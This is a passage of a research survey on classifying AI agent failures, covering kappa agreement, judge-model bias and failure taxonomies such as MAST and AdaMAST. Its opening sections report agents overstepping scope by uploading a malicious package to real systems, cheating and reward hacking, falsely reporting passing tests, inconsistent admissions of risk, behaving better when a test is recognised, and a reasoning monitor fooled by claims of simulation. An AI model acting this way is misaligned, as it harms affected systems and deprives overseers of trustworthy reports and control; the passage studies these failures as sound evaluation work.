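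Harm depends partly on luck, so it shouldn't be used to judge how badly an agent behaved. Anthropic reported in July that the Opus 4.7 runs had caused the most serious damage, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which were examining new packages in isolated environments. The same package could have done far more damage on ordinary computers.

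Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* also rates harm separately from conduct. It covers 3,607 incidents from public posts, and a model gives each one every label that applies. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2% and reward hacking in 6.0%. The harm was negligible in 40.7% and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and they have the same reporting bias as GitHub issues, so these figures don't show how often agents misbehave.

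### What a trace can show about intent

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents during the summer, although the traces stayed the same. In July, it considered them closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and what its developers intend). On August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security together with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm for a narrow task. In September, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and regretted its strong claims in July about what the models had believed, because they had relied on what the models wrote.

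The upload may have been an honest mistake. The prompt contained a false statement about internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a real-looking website doesn't prove that an agent has left the exercise. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route in replays where it was told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

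Weaker evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. When such evidence was added as Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the added evidence, so a mistaken belief about the target can't fully explain its behavior.

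Over-persistence explains some of the rest. On this view, an agent that has begun a course of action tends to continue it, and interprets new evidence in ways that let it continue. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in 40% when it took three turns in between. The same pattern appeared in the two other incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. An agent with this problem might need frequent reminders, or a separate check before each risky action.

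Deliberate deception would be more worrying, because a developer could no longer rely on the agent's reports. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when a question was described as a private note, and 13% otherwise. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its earlier admission in 56% of cases. These answers can't all be honest reports of one stable belief. But Anthropic calls the effect of privacy small, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. When Anthropic examined the model's internal states, it found only weak signs that they didn't match the model's statements.

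Other evaluations show the same ambiguity. AISI found that models, when asked, called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating at all. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, and suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Some cases are clearer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. This shows that its reasoning included the rule before it acted, which is useful to record even if its motive remains uncertain.

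A low rate of misconduct in a test is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect either better training or a model's recognition that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for newer models' better behaviour.

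A persuasive trace can also mislead an annotator. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the claim in the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. As a precaution, annotators can label the actions, permissions and consequences before they read the agent's reasoning. They can then record "stated that the target was simulated" as something the agent wrote, and mark its motive "unknown" unless an experiment, such as replaying the run with a clearer instruction, supports a particular motive.

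## Agreement between annotators and the comparison of failure rates

A failure rate depends on the annotator who assigns the labels as well as on the agent. If one annotator labels the web shop's false report as a skipped check and another labels it as an invented result, they will report different rates of these two failures for the same traces. Kappa shows how serious this problem is for a given set of labels.

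### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items to which the two annotators gave the same label. Chance agreement is the share on which they would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower.

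Suppose two annotators check 100 traces for false claims of success.

| | Second annotator: label | Second annotator: no label |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: label | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: no label | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agreed on 90 of the 100 traces. Each applied the label to 10% of the traces, so by chance they would both apply it to 1% (10% × 10%) and both leave it off 81% (90% × 90%). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

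The 90% agreement is high because most of the traces contain no false claim. Of the 15 traces that at least one annotator labeled, they agree on only 5. If the label were common, and both annotators had applied it to 45 traces, each alone to 5 more, and neither to the remaining 45, they would still agree on 90 traces. But chance agreement would then be 50%, and kappa would be 0.80. The same ten disagreements can produce different kappas for a rare failure and a common one, so it helps to publish the four counts along with kappa.

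Kappa is undefined for a label that no annotator uses, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. This happened in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), where two people labeled 12 runs and neither marked a hallucination as decisive. Their agreement on this label doesn't show whether they would recognise a decisive hallucination.

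Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". That name is a convention from the 1970s, and whether 0.65 is good enough depends on what the labels are for.

### Three or more annotators

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for larger groups of annotators. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on a trace, averaged over all traces. If two of three annotators choose "planning" and the third chooses "tool use", one of the three pairs agrees, so the trace scores 1/3. For chance agreement, the researcher pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share of the total and adds the squares.

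*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports agreement on 536 failures of multi-agent systems, each labeled by three people. Pairs of annotators agreed on the main category 89.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.62. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 73%, which is possible only if one category received at least 73% of the labels. For repeated or stalled progress, kappa was 0.37, so an overall figure can hide a category that people struggle to apply. This category matters because step repetition is the most common label in MAST.

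Practice also raises kappa. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached 0.85 in their fifth round of labeling. The 0.88 for MAST also came from final rounds, and Li and colleagues reached 0.61 to 0.79 only after revising their definitions. These annotators had worked on the definitions for a long time, so new users of a taxonomy may agree less. The AutoResearch experts found it easier to agree on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures in the agent's thinking, and they treat their results on failures in thinking as less certain.

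### One category and six orders

Beesetty (2026) examined how much a failure rate depends on how researchers measure it, in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. The study is about models solving mathematical word problems, not agents, but agent researchers use the same procedure.

Twelve models solved school-level problems in eleven languages. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, then read each solution and quoted any evidence it found for each type of failure. Beesetty was mainly interested in "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. The main alternative was "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are right and a later mistake affects the rest of the solution. The other categories were format errors and everything else.

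Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, almost always collapse and drift together. To give each answer one label, Beesetty's software tested the categories in a set order and stopped at the first match. It tested collapse first, and collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When it tested drift first, drift was the most common in eleven. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

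Using the same order for every model does not solve the problem, because models differ in how often their failures overlap. With collapse tested first, it accounted for 78.3% of the failures of Mistral-Nemo-12b and 62.5% of those of Claude Sonnet 5. With drift first, Mistral-Nemo's share was at most 25.7%, while Sonnet's was 51.6%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on a choice that a reader might not even notice. (Sonnet was also judging its own solutions here, which may have made its failures look tidier.)

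Zhao and colleagues also use a first-match rule, so the share of runs they report for each type could change with the order of the types, depending on how many runs fit more than one.

### The judge and the native speakers

Beesetty then had native speakers of all eleven languages judge 179 of the solutions. They almost always agreed with the judge model on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. On the 142 solutions that the native speakers considered wrong, agreement about collapse was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.093.

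| | Native speaker: collapse | Native speaker: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge model: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or about 51%, when chance alone would have produced 46%.

A kappa this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applies it differently from everyone else. To test this, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions. The two rounds of human labels had a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 solutions where both annotators gave a definite answer, but neither round had a kappa above 0.094 with the judge. People could therefore apply the category, and the low kappa was due to how the judge applied it.

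The judge's low agreement with the human annotators was mostly due to its instructions. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions that the annotators had received, its agreement with the second round of human labels on 106 solutions rose from 0.147 to 0.636, nearly as high as the agreement between the two annotators.

The original prompt differed from the human instructions in four ways. It counted parts of the problem that the model had invented as well as parts it had noticed, it gave no example, and it told the judge both to look for evidence of every failure type and to compare the solution with the reference answer. Beesetty did not test these differences separately. The example may also have led both people and the model to the same narrow reading of "collapse", in which case a different example might give a different rate.

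Two teams could therefore use the same taxonomy and judge model but write different prompts, and publish failure rates that are barely comparable. Teams should publish their prompts and definitions together.

### Broken problems

In this sample, the judge assigned collapse 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers did. Much of the excess came from two broken problems rather than from a general tendency to over-assign the label.

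The reference answer of 89% depends on the spots on a character's puppies, which the English version mentions but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out. The translated text supports an answer of 11%. All twelve models got both problems wrong in both languages, mostly because they solved the problems as translated. The judge labeled 27 of these 32 solutions as collapse, while the two rounds of native speakers labeled 4 and 8. Excluding the round of testing that contained the two problems reduced the judge's excess from 1.81 times to 1.17 times. Kappa rose only to 0.180, so the two problems do not explain the disagreement over individual solutions.

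Beesetty found other defects by comparing the numbers in each translation. The Chinese version of a problem about vacant apartments was missing a number, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. This check missed the defect in the puppy problem because the translators had dropped a description but kept every number.

The same thing could easily happen with agents. If a grader wrongly rejects a correct result, as CORE-Bench's did, a judge told that the run failed may look for a mistake by the agent and find one, and the benchmark's defect is then counted as a planning failure.

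Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Change the order of the tests and see whether the most common category changes.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.
4. If the judge and the people differ mostly in one direction, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a rate.

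The third check is based on experience with the first six languages that had results. The judge was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the human annotators in these languages, because the models did best in them.

The study is limited because it tests one category that Beesetty invented, on problems with only eight underlying structures, and because Beesetty personally reviewed one of the languages. It cannot show how unreliable other taxonomies are. The checks are still worth running because they take little work, and the first two need no new human labels if the judge has recorded every category that fits.

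### Labeling whole debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that debate a question over several rounds. Its taxonomy, built from 3,211 failed debates, has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate can receive several labels.

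To label the debates, a model first summarized each one, quoted evidence and suggested tags. Later steps matched the tags to the taxonomy. On 200 debates that people had also labeled, this method scored an F1 of 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on narrow ones.

When Pitre and colleagues instead gave models a whole debate and asked for the labels directly, the results were poor and uneven, especially for narrow categories. The models could sometimes identify a consensus or recovery failure, but they struggled when a label required them to follow a piece of evidence through the debate, link a failure to a particular turn, or decide whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

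Judge models have similar trouble with coding agents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they matched people well on questions such as whether an agent had exhausted its resources, but less well on whether it had followed its instructions, which a judge can only assess by tracking every action in a long log. Judges can sometimes assess whole runs well, though. *EVIDENT* (2026) sorts runs of agents that operate a screen into four outcomes, and three judges agreed with people at 0.82 to 0.87. Most of the remaining disagreements were about whether the agent had seen evidence for its claims, and few were about whether it had completed the task.

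The annotators in the debate study agreed fairly well, but the measure overstates their agreement because it does not correct for chance. Pitre and colleagues divided the number of labels that annotators shared by the number that any of them used, which gave 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones. Their labeling method found recovery failures in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%, so two people who assigned those labels to every debate without reading it would also overlap a great deal.

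The study's main comparison has a related weakness. Recovery failures appeared in 94% of failed debates but only 37% of successful ones, and Pitre and colleagues conclude that the key difference is whether agents recover from their mistakes. But nearly any debate that ends with the wrong answer fits their definition of a recovery failure, which is a group failing to find, repair or keep the better-supported answer.

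Pitre and colleagues also used different prompts for failed and successful debates. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones asked for any errors and did not reveal the outcome. Communication errors were recorded more often in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to minor issues that only the second prompt picked up, so they interpret only large gaps. Running the second prompt on both groups would have been a fairer test.

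### When judge models agree with each other

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows that checking one judge model against another, to avoid the expense of human labels, can be misleading. The task was to decide whether later research had answered a scientific question. It did not involve agents' failures, but the labels required the same kind of judgement.

| Who labeled the 90 items | Kappa |
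|---|---|
| The same judge model, run again | 0.91–0.95 |
| Two of the newest judge models | 0.60 |
| Each of five judge models and a professional annotation team | 0.17–0.26 |
| The professional team and a non-expert | 0.17 |

The first row measures consistency, so a judge that always makes the same mistake scores perfectly on it. Agreement in the second row may reflect shared training as much as shared insight. These two rows make the labels look reasonably reliable, but two careful people could barely agree on them. Mao concludes that the categories are at fault, whereas Beesetty's second round of human labels suggested that the judge's prompt was. Both needed labels from more than one person to distinguish between these explanations.

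Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. They used pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but ρ was 0.56, so all three were worth only 1.4. When such models agree, they are usually right, but the third vote adds very little to the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) has a similar result: all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

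Judge models do not always agree on agents' failures, either. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on failure modes with a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task, even though the comparison covered only failures that both had found. Such disagreement is a useful warning, because at least one judge must be wrong when two choose different labels for a single-label category, but agreement would not show that either is right.

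A claim that a judge agrees with humans should also say which humans, because the level of agreement can depend on who gave the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from experts and from crowdworkers. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', although each group's average ratings were reliable.

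### Right totals and wrong labels

A developer who opens a run labeled "planning failure" needs that label to be right, but an evaluator who only wants to know how common planning failures are can tolerate wrong labels if the errors cancel out.

Two sets of labels can give similar failure rates while disagreeing about which answers failed. Excluding the round with the broken problems, Beesetty's judge found collapse in 56.5% of the wrong answers and the native speakers found it in 48.2%. Kappa was only 0.180, so they often flagged different answers. Beesetty notes that low agreement on items does not imply unstable overall rates, but had too few human labels per model to test whether the models' rankings would hold.

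Judge models can also agree well with human annotators and still produce very different pass rates. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people and several judge models graded 100 agent runs as pass or fail. The human majority passed 44 runs, one judge model passed 34, and another passed 51. The published error counts give these two judges kappas of 0.71 and 0.74, respectively, with the human majority. Two evaluators using different judges could therefore both cite a respectable kappa but report success rates 17 points apart for the same runs.

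The size of this bias is easy to calculate. Two numbers describe a judge's errors: its sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. Then

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge finds 80% of planning failures and wrongly labels 10% of other runs as planning failures. If the true rates for two agents are 10% and 30%, the judge will report 17% and 31%, which makes a threefold difference look less than twofold.

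*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both numbers from a sample that people have labeled, and using them to correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first agent, this gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 10%, as it should.

The correction works for both agents only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both. For example, both agents might fail at planning in 10% of runs, but the second agent's long explanations might lead the judge to wrongly label 20% of its other runs as planning failures. The judge would then report 17% for the first agent and 26% for the second. If the evaluator corrected both figures using the first agent's error rates, the results would be 10% and 23%. The correction would widen the gap from 9 to 13 percentage points, even though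 the agents fail equally often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which judge models ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower because they were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points. A method that used separate human-labeled samples for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

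Mao's results are more reassuring. Three judges each checked four conclusions about which systems did better. Nine of the twelve comparisons came out the same way, three were ties, and none was reversed. But all three judges were OpenAI models, which may share a bias towards one system, and the study had no answer key. Fiedler's study had one, so it is the better guide to what can go wrong.

### What must hold before comparing two agents

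Comparing two agents' failures requires giving them the same tasks and comparable limits on time and steps. Otherwise a difference in their failures may come from the tasks, as it may have for the agents that Gao and colleagues compared.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to report each type of failure as a share of all runs or only of failed runs. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors made up a larger share of the failed debates when agents had tools, but retrieval made these errors less common overall. A chart of only the failed debates would therefore suggest that retrieval makes consensus worse. Reporting shares of all runs avoids this problem and shows developers how much they could gain by fixing each type of failure.

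Labels have to mean the same thing for both agents being compared, which is hard to guarantee. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier claim for this reason. Three agents planned a trip, and one of them had been given the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the judge's hallucination rate rose from 29% to 55%, at first seemingly because the error was spreading.

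But the judge flagged any statement that contradicted the facts, including warnings such as "the booking record has the wrong city". When Rodrigues had three other judges separate what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else, the 26.5-point increase became a 2-point decrease, indistinguishable from zero. No person has checked the new labels yet, and later trials gave small differences in both directions. The original label was still clearly unsuitable for this comparison, because agents that read more messages have more errors to report.

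The labeling procedure must stay fixed, even in details that seem trivial. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, the judge's agreement with its own earlier labels fell to 0.57. An evaluator who improves a prompt after labeling the first agent's traces has to relabel them. If categories overlap, the judge should record every one that applies, so that the evaluator can compare how often each occurs without relying on an order of precedence.

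People should check the judge on traces from both agents, with enough examples of the failure being measured. If a sample contains ten planning failures and the judge finds eight, its true sensitivity could be from about 44% to 97%. Random sampling is inefficient when a failure is rare, so the team may want to pick more of the traces that the judge flagged. It must also include some unflagged traces to find failures the judge missed, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

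Finally, the comparison needs enough runs. With 100 runs per agent, failure rates of 20% and 30% could easily differ by chance. Adding judges does not help much. Hossain and colleagues show that counting ten judges' votes on 100 items as 1,000 separate observations produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted items did not.

The smaller the gap between two agents, the more strictly a team needs to apply these checks. Fiedler's judges shifted a comparison by 16 to 18 points, so judge error could account for a 5-point difference unless people have checked the judge on both agents. Errors of that size could not explain the 45-point difference Zhao and colleagues found in how often two pairings of model and harness stalled or ran out of budget. The order of their categories might still explain part of it, since changing the order moved Beesetty's figure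 by 50 points. Recording every failure type that fits each run would show whether it does.

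## Fixed lists against lists drawn from one system's own traces

Comparing two agents requires labels that mean the same thing for both, which is easiest if everyone uses the same published list. MAST is a fixed taxonomy because its builders settled the categories before anyone applied them to the web shop's agent. The shop could instead build an induced taxonomy from its own traces. That list might include a category MAST lacks, such as choosing the wrong module, but the shop couldn't use it to compare failure rates with a competitor that had induced a different list.

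### The argument for a shared list

A shared list lets later studies check what earlier ones suggested, because they use the same definitions. Step repetition is the most common label in MAST's own data, but it may not be a major cause of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to another system and found step repetition in 71% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of how an agent explores.

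Familiar labels also make it easy to confuse old numbers with new ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports rates for MAST's failure modes "across our trajectories", such as 11.8% for disobeying the task specification and 9.1% for incorrect verification. The rates match MAST's published shares to the decimal, so they probably describe MAST's traces.

Developers can also apply a shared list in a new domain instead of building a new list. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes using MAST on agents that investigate incidents and query logs in corporate IT.

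*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) makes a broader argument for common categories. It merged more than sixty named failure categories from 27 papers into six clusters, such as tool use, planning and the loss of state over a long run. It treats agreement between separate teams as better evidence for a taxonomy than one team's internal consistency. But it kept merging categories until each cluster matched a distinct stage of an agent's work, which produced some of that agreement. The clusters are also too broad to show what needs fixing.

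Some knowledge of one model's failures seems to carry over to others. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that small and large models of the same family made similar mistakes in similar proportions on maths problems, even when one had 1.5 billion parameters and the other 72 billion. A model labelled the mistakes, so its labelling biases may account for part of the similarity. Agents' failures also depend on their tools and harness, which these maths problems did not involve.

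### What a fixed list can miss

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed taxonomy cannot reveal failures its builders did not anticipate. In one example, from a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model in 94 of the 112 wrong runs that used Python. Some agents cross-checked their work, but only for consistency within the same wrong model, so they never found the mistake. An annotator using MAST could label this incorrect verification, which is accurate but omits why the check failed.

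Fixed lists can also reflect the kind of traces their builders studied. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classifies failures from 22 incident reports on one agent system in daily use. None of these failures visibly spoiled a task or set off an alarm, and people discovered them hours to months later. MAST's builders had little chance of seeing such failures because they worked from benchmark runs, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong or missing answer.

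### How AdaMAST builds a list

The most extensively tested method for drawing a list of agent failures from traces is AdaMAST, from *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (called ATLAS in an earlier version). Mert Cemri and several others who built MAST also worked on AdaMAST. It uses no human-written categories or human-labeled traces.

Every AdaMAST list has three axes. System-level categories could apply to almost any agent, such as stopping too early. Role-specific categories belong to a particular agent in a team, such as a refiner that fails to improve an answer after criticism. Domain-specific categories belong to the subject, such as breaking a physical law in a science question. A language model fills in the axes as follows:

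1. It reads a varied sample of traces and describes the domain, its vocabulary and its common errors.
2. It works out each agent's role from its behaviour, and how the agents pass work to each other. Ordinary software separately searches for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and cut-off output.
3. It proposes categories for each axis in two passes and merges those that overlap.
4. It removes duplicates across the axes, checks names and placement, and repairs gaps.

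In 203 recorded uses of the procedure, the median list shrank from 24 proposed categories to 20.

The axes are headings that divide a list, and a run can receive any number of labels under each. They are not dimensions in the formal sense, which would require an annotator to choose one answer on each. The role heading can be empty, as it was for three sets of academic questions where AdaMAST found no role-specific categories. For Claude Code, a coding agent that works alone, AdaMAST used the role heading for phases of work (planning, editing and verifying).

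A new list must then pass an agreement test. Four judge models look for errors in five held-out traces, pool their findings, and keep each error that at least two judges support. They assign each error to an axis and then to a category, and can discuss their choices for up to two rounds. The target is an average kappa of 0.75 between pairs of judges, with a coverage score of at least 0.70. If the list falls short, AdaMAST edits it and tries again on another five traces, for up to five rounds.

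This test is weaker than the figure makes it look. The target applies to broad areas of failure, so judges can reach it while disagreeing about narrow categories. They have also agreed on a set of errors before they start labeling. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which builds its lists from robots' records, warns that models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations of a failure, and four judges could agree on one of these.

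AdaMAST can revise a list when the system has changed and new failures appear. During one long experiment on olympiad maths problems, the list went from 36 categories to 16, so failure counts from the start and end are not comparable without relabeling.

### The invented run under an induced list

AdaMAST derived its 32 categories for Claude Code from repairs to public software. A list drawn from the web shop's own traces would be somewhat different, but several of these categories fit the invented run well.

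| Step | Categories that could apply | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3. Plans and edits the wrong module | Wrong target module | Role (editing phase) |
| | Wrong component or layer targeted | Domain |
| 4. Tests time out | Execution environment mismatch, at a stretch | System |
| 5. Repeats the command | Runaway repetition or looping | System |
| 6. Reports that the tests pass | Proceeds despite tool or file errors | Role (editing phase) |

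The first and last rows fit the run better than MAST's labels did. But the first row puts one mistake in two categories, on different axes, although the procedure is supposed to remove such duplicates.

A common label may also be only weakly associated with failure. In 61 of 150 Claude Code runs, a judge found that the agent had run only some of the tests and reported overall success. Of those runs, 41% failed, compared with 34% of all runs. The agent changed too many unrelated files in only 12 runs, but 11 of those runs failed.

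### How far the lists overlap

The AdaMAST paper argues that different domains need different lists, and uses the Jaccard index to measure how much two lists overlap. The index is the number of categories the lists share divided by the number of distinct categories across both. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Suppose one list contains looping, timeout, wrong module and skipped test, and the other contains looping, timeout, wrong flight and wrong card. They share two of six categories, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33.

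Across lists for six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace, the average overlap score was 0.14. Two lists of 20 categories with that score would share about five. For system-level categories alone, the average was 0.47.

These figures show that AdaMAST produces different lists, but they are weaker evidence that the systems fail differently. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the errors that occur, the categories researchers choose for them, and the underlying modes of failure, which nobody observes directly. The procedure calls for domain-specific categories, which partly explains the low overlap between domains. The score also depends on how finely each list divides failures. If one list has "calculation error" and another has "rounding error" and "unit error", they share no categories even though they may describe the same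 mistakes.

The most useful comparison would be between two lists that AdaMAST induced from the same system. If their overlap were also about 0.14, the low overlap between domains would mean very little. There is some reason to expect such lists to differ, because AdaMAST induced between 13 and 21 categories from 5 to 40 traces of the same maths benchmark, and the number of categories did not rise steadily with the number of traces.

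### Agreement with TRAIL's experts

The researchers also tested whether people would recognise the induced categories. They used TRAIL's 117 traces of web research tasks, on which experts had already marked errors. AdaMAST induced 29 categories without access to those marks. Four judge models then labelled the traces twice with the same prompts, once with each list.

The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 when they used TRAIL's list and 0.682 when they used the induced list. This is surprising because the experts had used TRAIL's list themselves. The induced categories may be easier for a model to apply because they are more specific. When the judges also had to cite evidence for each label and discuss their answers, agreement with the induced list rose to 0.725.

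But these figures measure agreement on only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors). On TRAIL's 20 categories, kappa was about 0.34 even with the evidence and discussion. The 0.682 also depends on counting an error if at least one of the four judges reported it. Requiring two judges to agree lowers it to 0.500, and requiring three lowers it to 0.307.

Another result supports fixed lists. Of the 29 categories AdaMAST induced, 28 had a clear counterpart in TRAIL. Six of them, including confusing two entities and using the wrong date, fell under TRAIL's "incorrect problem identification". In this case, AdaMAST mostly split TRAIL's categories more finely and found almost nothing that TRAIL didn't cover.

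### Searching for better agent designs

A list can be useful even if its categories are not new, so the researchers tested whether induced lists improve agents. Their first test used AdaEvolve, a program that repeatedly has a model modify the design of an agent team and keeps the designs that score well. One version gave the model a free-text reflection on the previous design's failures, and the other gave it labels from the induced list with evidence from the traces. The two versions were otherwise the same.

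| Benchmark | Test problems | Before the search | Free text | Induced list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (competitive programming) | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and maths questions) | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (university maths) | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

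The induced list did better on all five benchmarks. On the three small ones, the gains were one to three problems, but repeated searches support them. The induced list did better in all four searches on TheoremQA and in four of five on DROP, with one tie. The two larger tests were each run only once.

MAST was tried only on OlympiadBench, where it reached 89.5%. The induced list solved about 16 more of the 655 problems, a lead that is hard to dismiss as luck in the test set, although another search might have found a different design. The induced list's lead over free text may partly reflect a longer search, since its search ran for 97 rounds and the free-text search ended after 26. But the induced list was already ahead by round 10, with a score of 0.40 on the 20 practice problems against a best of 0.30 for free text, so the longer search can't be the whole explanation.

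On MMLU-Pro, the average score was 37.8% with the list from the matching domain, 35.6% with a list from TheoremQA, and 33.3% with one from competitive programming. This order is what AdaMAST would lead one to expect, but the gaps are only one or two problems out of 40.

Another test on TheoremQA kept the diagnosis the same and changed only its form. Accuracy was 56.7% with either labels or raw excerpts from the traces, and 61.1% with a prose summary. The researchers conclude that the benefit doesn't come from presenting feedback as categories, and emphasise that a list is reusable. The feedback's position in the prompt seemed to matter more. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 63.3% across three positions, though each was tested with only one search.

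### Checks during a run

The second test used the lists while agents were working. SWE-agent, running GPT-5, attempted 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. In three of the four versions, it had to stop and review its recent work after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting. Those three differed only in what guided the review.

| Guide for the review | Repairs completed |
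|---|---|
| No review | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| MAST | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Induced list | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The comparison is well controlled because the three reviews happened at the same points and under the same rules. But the induced list beat MAST by only one repair, in one run of the experiment. The larger differences are also small, with free-text review gaining five repairs over no review, and a list gaining four over free text.

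The induced list also had an advantage over MAST because AdaMAST built it from SWE-agent's earlier attempts at the same tasks. The list may describe how these particular repairs tend to go wrong, though it contains no solutions. A stricter test would induce the list from some tasks and try it on others.

The researchers ran a similar experiment three times with Claude Code and the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent completed 96 of 150 attempts unaided, 101 with MAST and 106 with the induced list. The unaided agent lacked the extra checks and the chance to make repairs after them, so comparing the induced list with MAST is fairer. The difference of five successes between the two lists is again too small to settle the question.

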